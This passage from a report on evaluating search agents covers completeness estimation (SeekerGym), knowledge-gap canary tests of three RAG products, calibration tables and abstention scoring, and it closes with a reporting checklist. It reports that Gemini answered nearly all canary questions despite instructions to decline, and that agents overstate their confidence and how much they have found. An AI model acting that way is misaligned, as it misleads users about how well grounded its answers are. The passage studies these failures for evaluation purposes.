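None of the eight scenarios is specifically about a long series of failed searches, and the benchmark's main measures don't include how many calls an agent makes before it stops. *AgentAbstain* mentions a parallel study by Luo, Wen and Wang that does measure how quickly agents stop.

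### SeekerGym and the share still to be found

An agent that claims to have searched enough is estimating what it hasn't found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests that estimate directly. The agent sees the opening summary of a document and writes queries to find the document's other passages. The tester knows exactly how many passages there are. The test uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research.

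In the best realistic set-ups, agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. GPT-oss-20b found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages when the history the harness gave it contained only the distinct passages retrieved so far, but 30.2% when the history contained every query and result.

For the second part, the researchers gave six models the same sets of passages and asked what share of the document each set represented. Four did worse than they would have by always answering with the average share. When the true share was close to zero, all six overestimated it.

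The researchers then used each model's errors on a separate set of examples to choose a margin, *q*, for its estimates. If *ĉ* is the model's estimate, the true share should lie between *ĉ* − *q* and *ĉ* + *q* at least 90% of the time. On Wikipedia, *q* ranged from 0.38 for GPT-oss-120b to 0.74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These margins are too wide for a strict stopping rule. Kim and colleagues suggest stopping when *ĉ* − *q* reaches a chosen level. Even if GPT-oss-120b estimated that it had found everything, the rule would only support the claim that it had found at least 62%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure would be 26%. If a user wanted 90% completeness, neither model could ever meet the rule for stopping.

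All six are small or older models, so newer ones may estimate better. The test also treats one document as the complete account of its topic, and every passage the agent looks for exists. The skill still matters when a source is missing, because an agent that overestimates how many of the board's standards it has seen will be too confident that Part 3 doesn't exist if it hasn't found it.

### Knowledge-gap canaries

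*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tests three commercial products with "knowledge-gap canaries", which are questions whose answers are missing from a document collection. Any answer to a canary is a warning that the system isn't relying on its documents. The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each of 1,000 factual questions. For 18 questions, the collected page turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these as canaries and asked every question three times, which made 54 canary trials per product.

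The researchers used the penalty scoring described earlier, with penalties from 1 to 9. Any answer to a canary counted as wrong, even if it was true. The last two columns show the average score per question.

| Product | Canaries answered (%) | Right when it answered (%) | Declined (%) | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22.2 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 0.925 | 0.757 |
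| Gemini | 98.1 | 97.0 | 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7 | 97.5 | 11.1 | 0.840 | 0.645 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, while the other two answered 12 and 9. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were correct, so an ordinary accuracy score would have counted most of them as successes.

OpenAI's product came first under every penalty tried by do Rosario and colleagues, a point they stress. At a penalty of 1, however, Gemini would have led by about 0.938 to 0.929 if they had counted true answers to canaries, given from memory, as right. Accepting answers from memory can therefore change a ranking, so a tester should decide whether to do so before seeing the results.

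The researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai. They found afterwards that the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents gave no answer, while their own product was not. This makes Gemini's result look worse, since Gemini answered despite the instruction.

Eighteen questions are enough to distinguish Gemini from the other two, but not those two from each other, since they differed by a single canary. The canaries were not paired with similar answerable questions, so they may differ from the other questions in ways that affect the result. The evidence that the answers are absent from the whole collection is that the page collected for each question lacks them. Another of the 1,000 documents could contain an answer, though this is unlikely when the questions cover unrelated topics.

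The trial runs also showed that the program for recognising abstentions was failing without warning. Its fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. The researchers fixed this before the main test. Testers can check for such faults by scoring a few replies whose correct labels they already know.

### Does stated confidence mean anything?

A test can also check whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration error measures the gap between the two. If an agent gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

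The first three rows below come from Chen and colleagues, who used their best search method on the fixed collection. The last three come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested newer models on harder questions with live web search.

| Model | Test | Right (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *BrowseComp-Plus* | 70.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | *BrowseComp-Plus* | 36.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | *BrowseComp-Plus* | 35.4 | 54.7 |
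| GPT-5.5 | *LoHoSearch* | 34.7 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *LoHoSearch* | 15.6 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *LoHoSearch* | 13.3 | 72 |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's confidence was far less reliable. The newer models had larger calibration errors, which suggests that good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to a harder one. These errors don't show that calibration has become worse, because the questions were much harder and some models left out the confidence figure.

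Chen and colleagues report that calibration error tends to fall as reasoning effort rises, but longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The error fell from 36% to 28% for the smaller gpt-oss model and stayed at about 40% for the larger one.

*Look It Up* (2025) found that web search made models more accurate overall but also overconfident. With search, GPT-5's scores on two measures of calibration, where lower is better, rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.15 to 0.29.

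Confidence scores can help rank answers even when the scores themselves are unreliable. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that answers given with 90–94% confidence on BrowseComp were right at most 53% of the time. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were more than twice as accurate as the average. A developer could still use a confidence threshold, but should base it on measured accuracy rather than assume that 90% confidence means a 90% chance of being right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) therefore reports calibration alongside AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier.

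*BrowseComp-Plus* and *LoHoSearch* contain only questions that have answers, so neither shows how confident an agent would be in the answer "0.10 milligrams" after failing to find Part 3. Asking the agent how confident it is in its answer to each version of a paired question would show whether its confidence falls when the evidence is missing.

### Three agents and three rankings

Suppose three agents take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Agent A always answers, agent B sometimes abstains, and agent C always abstains.

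| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, answerable | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong, answerable | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong, unanswerable | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Abstained, both kinds | 0 | 105 | 200 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −80 | +15 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −360 | −65 | 0 |

A ranks first by accuracy on the answerable questions, with 60% compared with 55% for B. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, B ranks first and A last. With a penalty of 3, C ranks first.

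B falls behind C once the penalty exceeds 55/40, or about 1.4. That threshold depends on the mix of questions as well as on B. If the test had 180 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones, the same behavior would give B 99 right answers and 32 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, B would score +3 and beat C. Making half the questions unanswerable gives a precise measure of abstention, but testers should reweight the results before predicting how an agent will do where missing sources are rare.

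If the questions are paired, A and C both have a paired accuracy of 0. B's could be anywhere from 30% to 55%, depending on how often it abstains on the twins of the questions it answers correctly. B's exact score can't be calculated from the totals in the table, so the tester has to keep the results for each pair.

### What an evaluation should report

- The numbers of right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and empty answers, separately for the answerable and missing versions. Crashes and timeouts belong in the total.
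- The share of pairs in which the agent handled both versions correctly.
- Accuracy with no search tool, and the share of correct answers that a retrieved document supports.
- Whether each abstention gave a true reason, and whether the agent claimed "not found" or "does not exist".
- The number of calls before the agent stopped, under at least two budgets, with the cost per correct response (Tokens Per Correctness is one such measure).
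- What the prompt disclosed about the budget, the scoring and permission to abstain.
- What the search tool returned after a miss, how the harness stored earlier results, and whether the agent had a final turn.
- Stated confidence compared with actual accuracy, in both versions.
- Scores under several penalties, with the proportion of unanswerable questions.
- How the tester checked that the evidence was missing, including which documents people read.
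- The number of different questions as well as the number of runs, with a margin of error. Asking 18 questions three times doesn't provide 54 independent tests.
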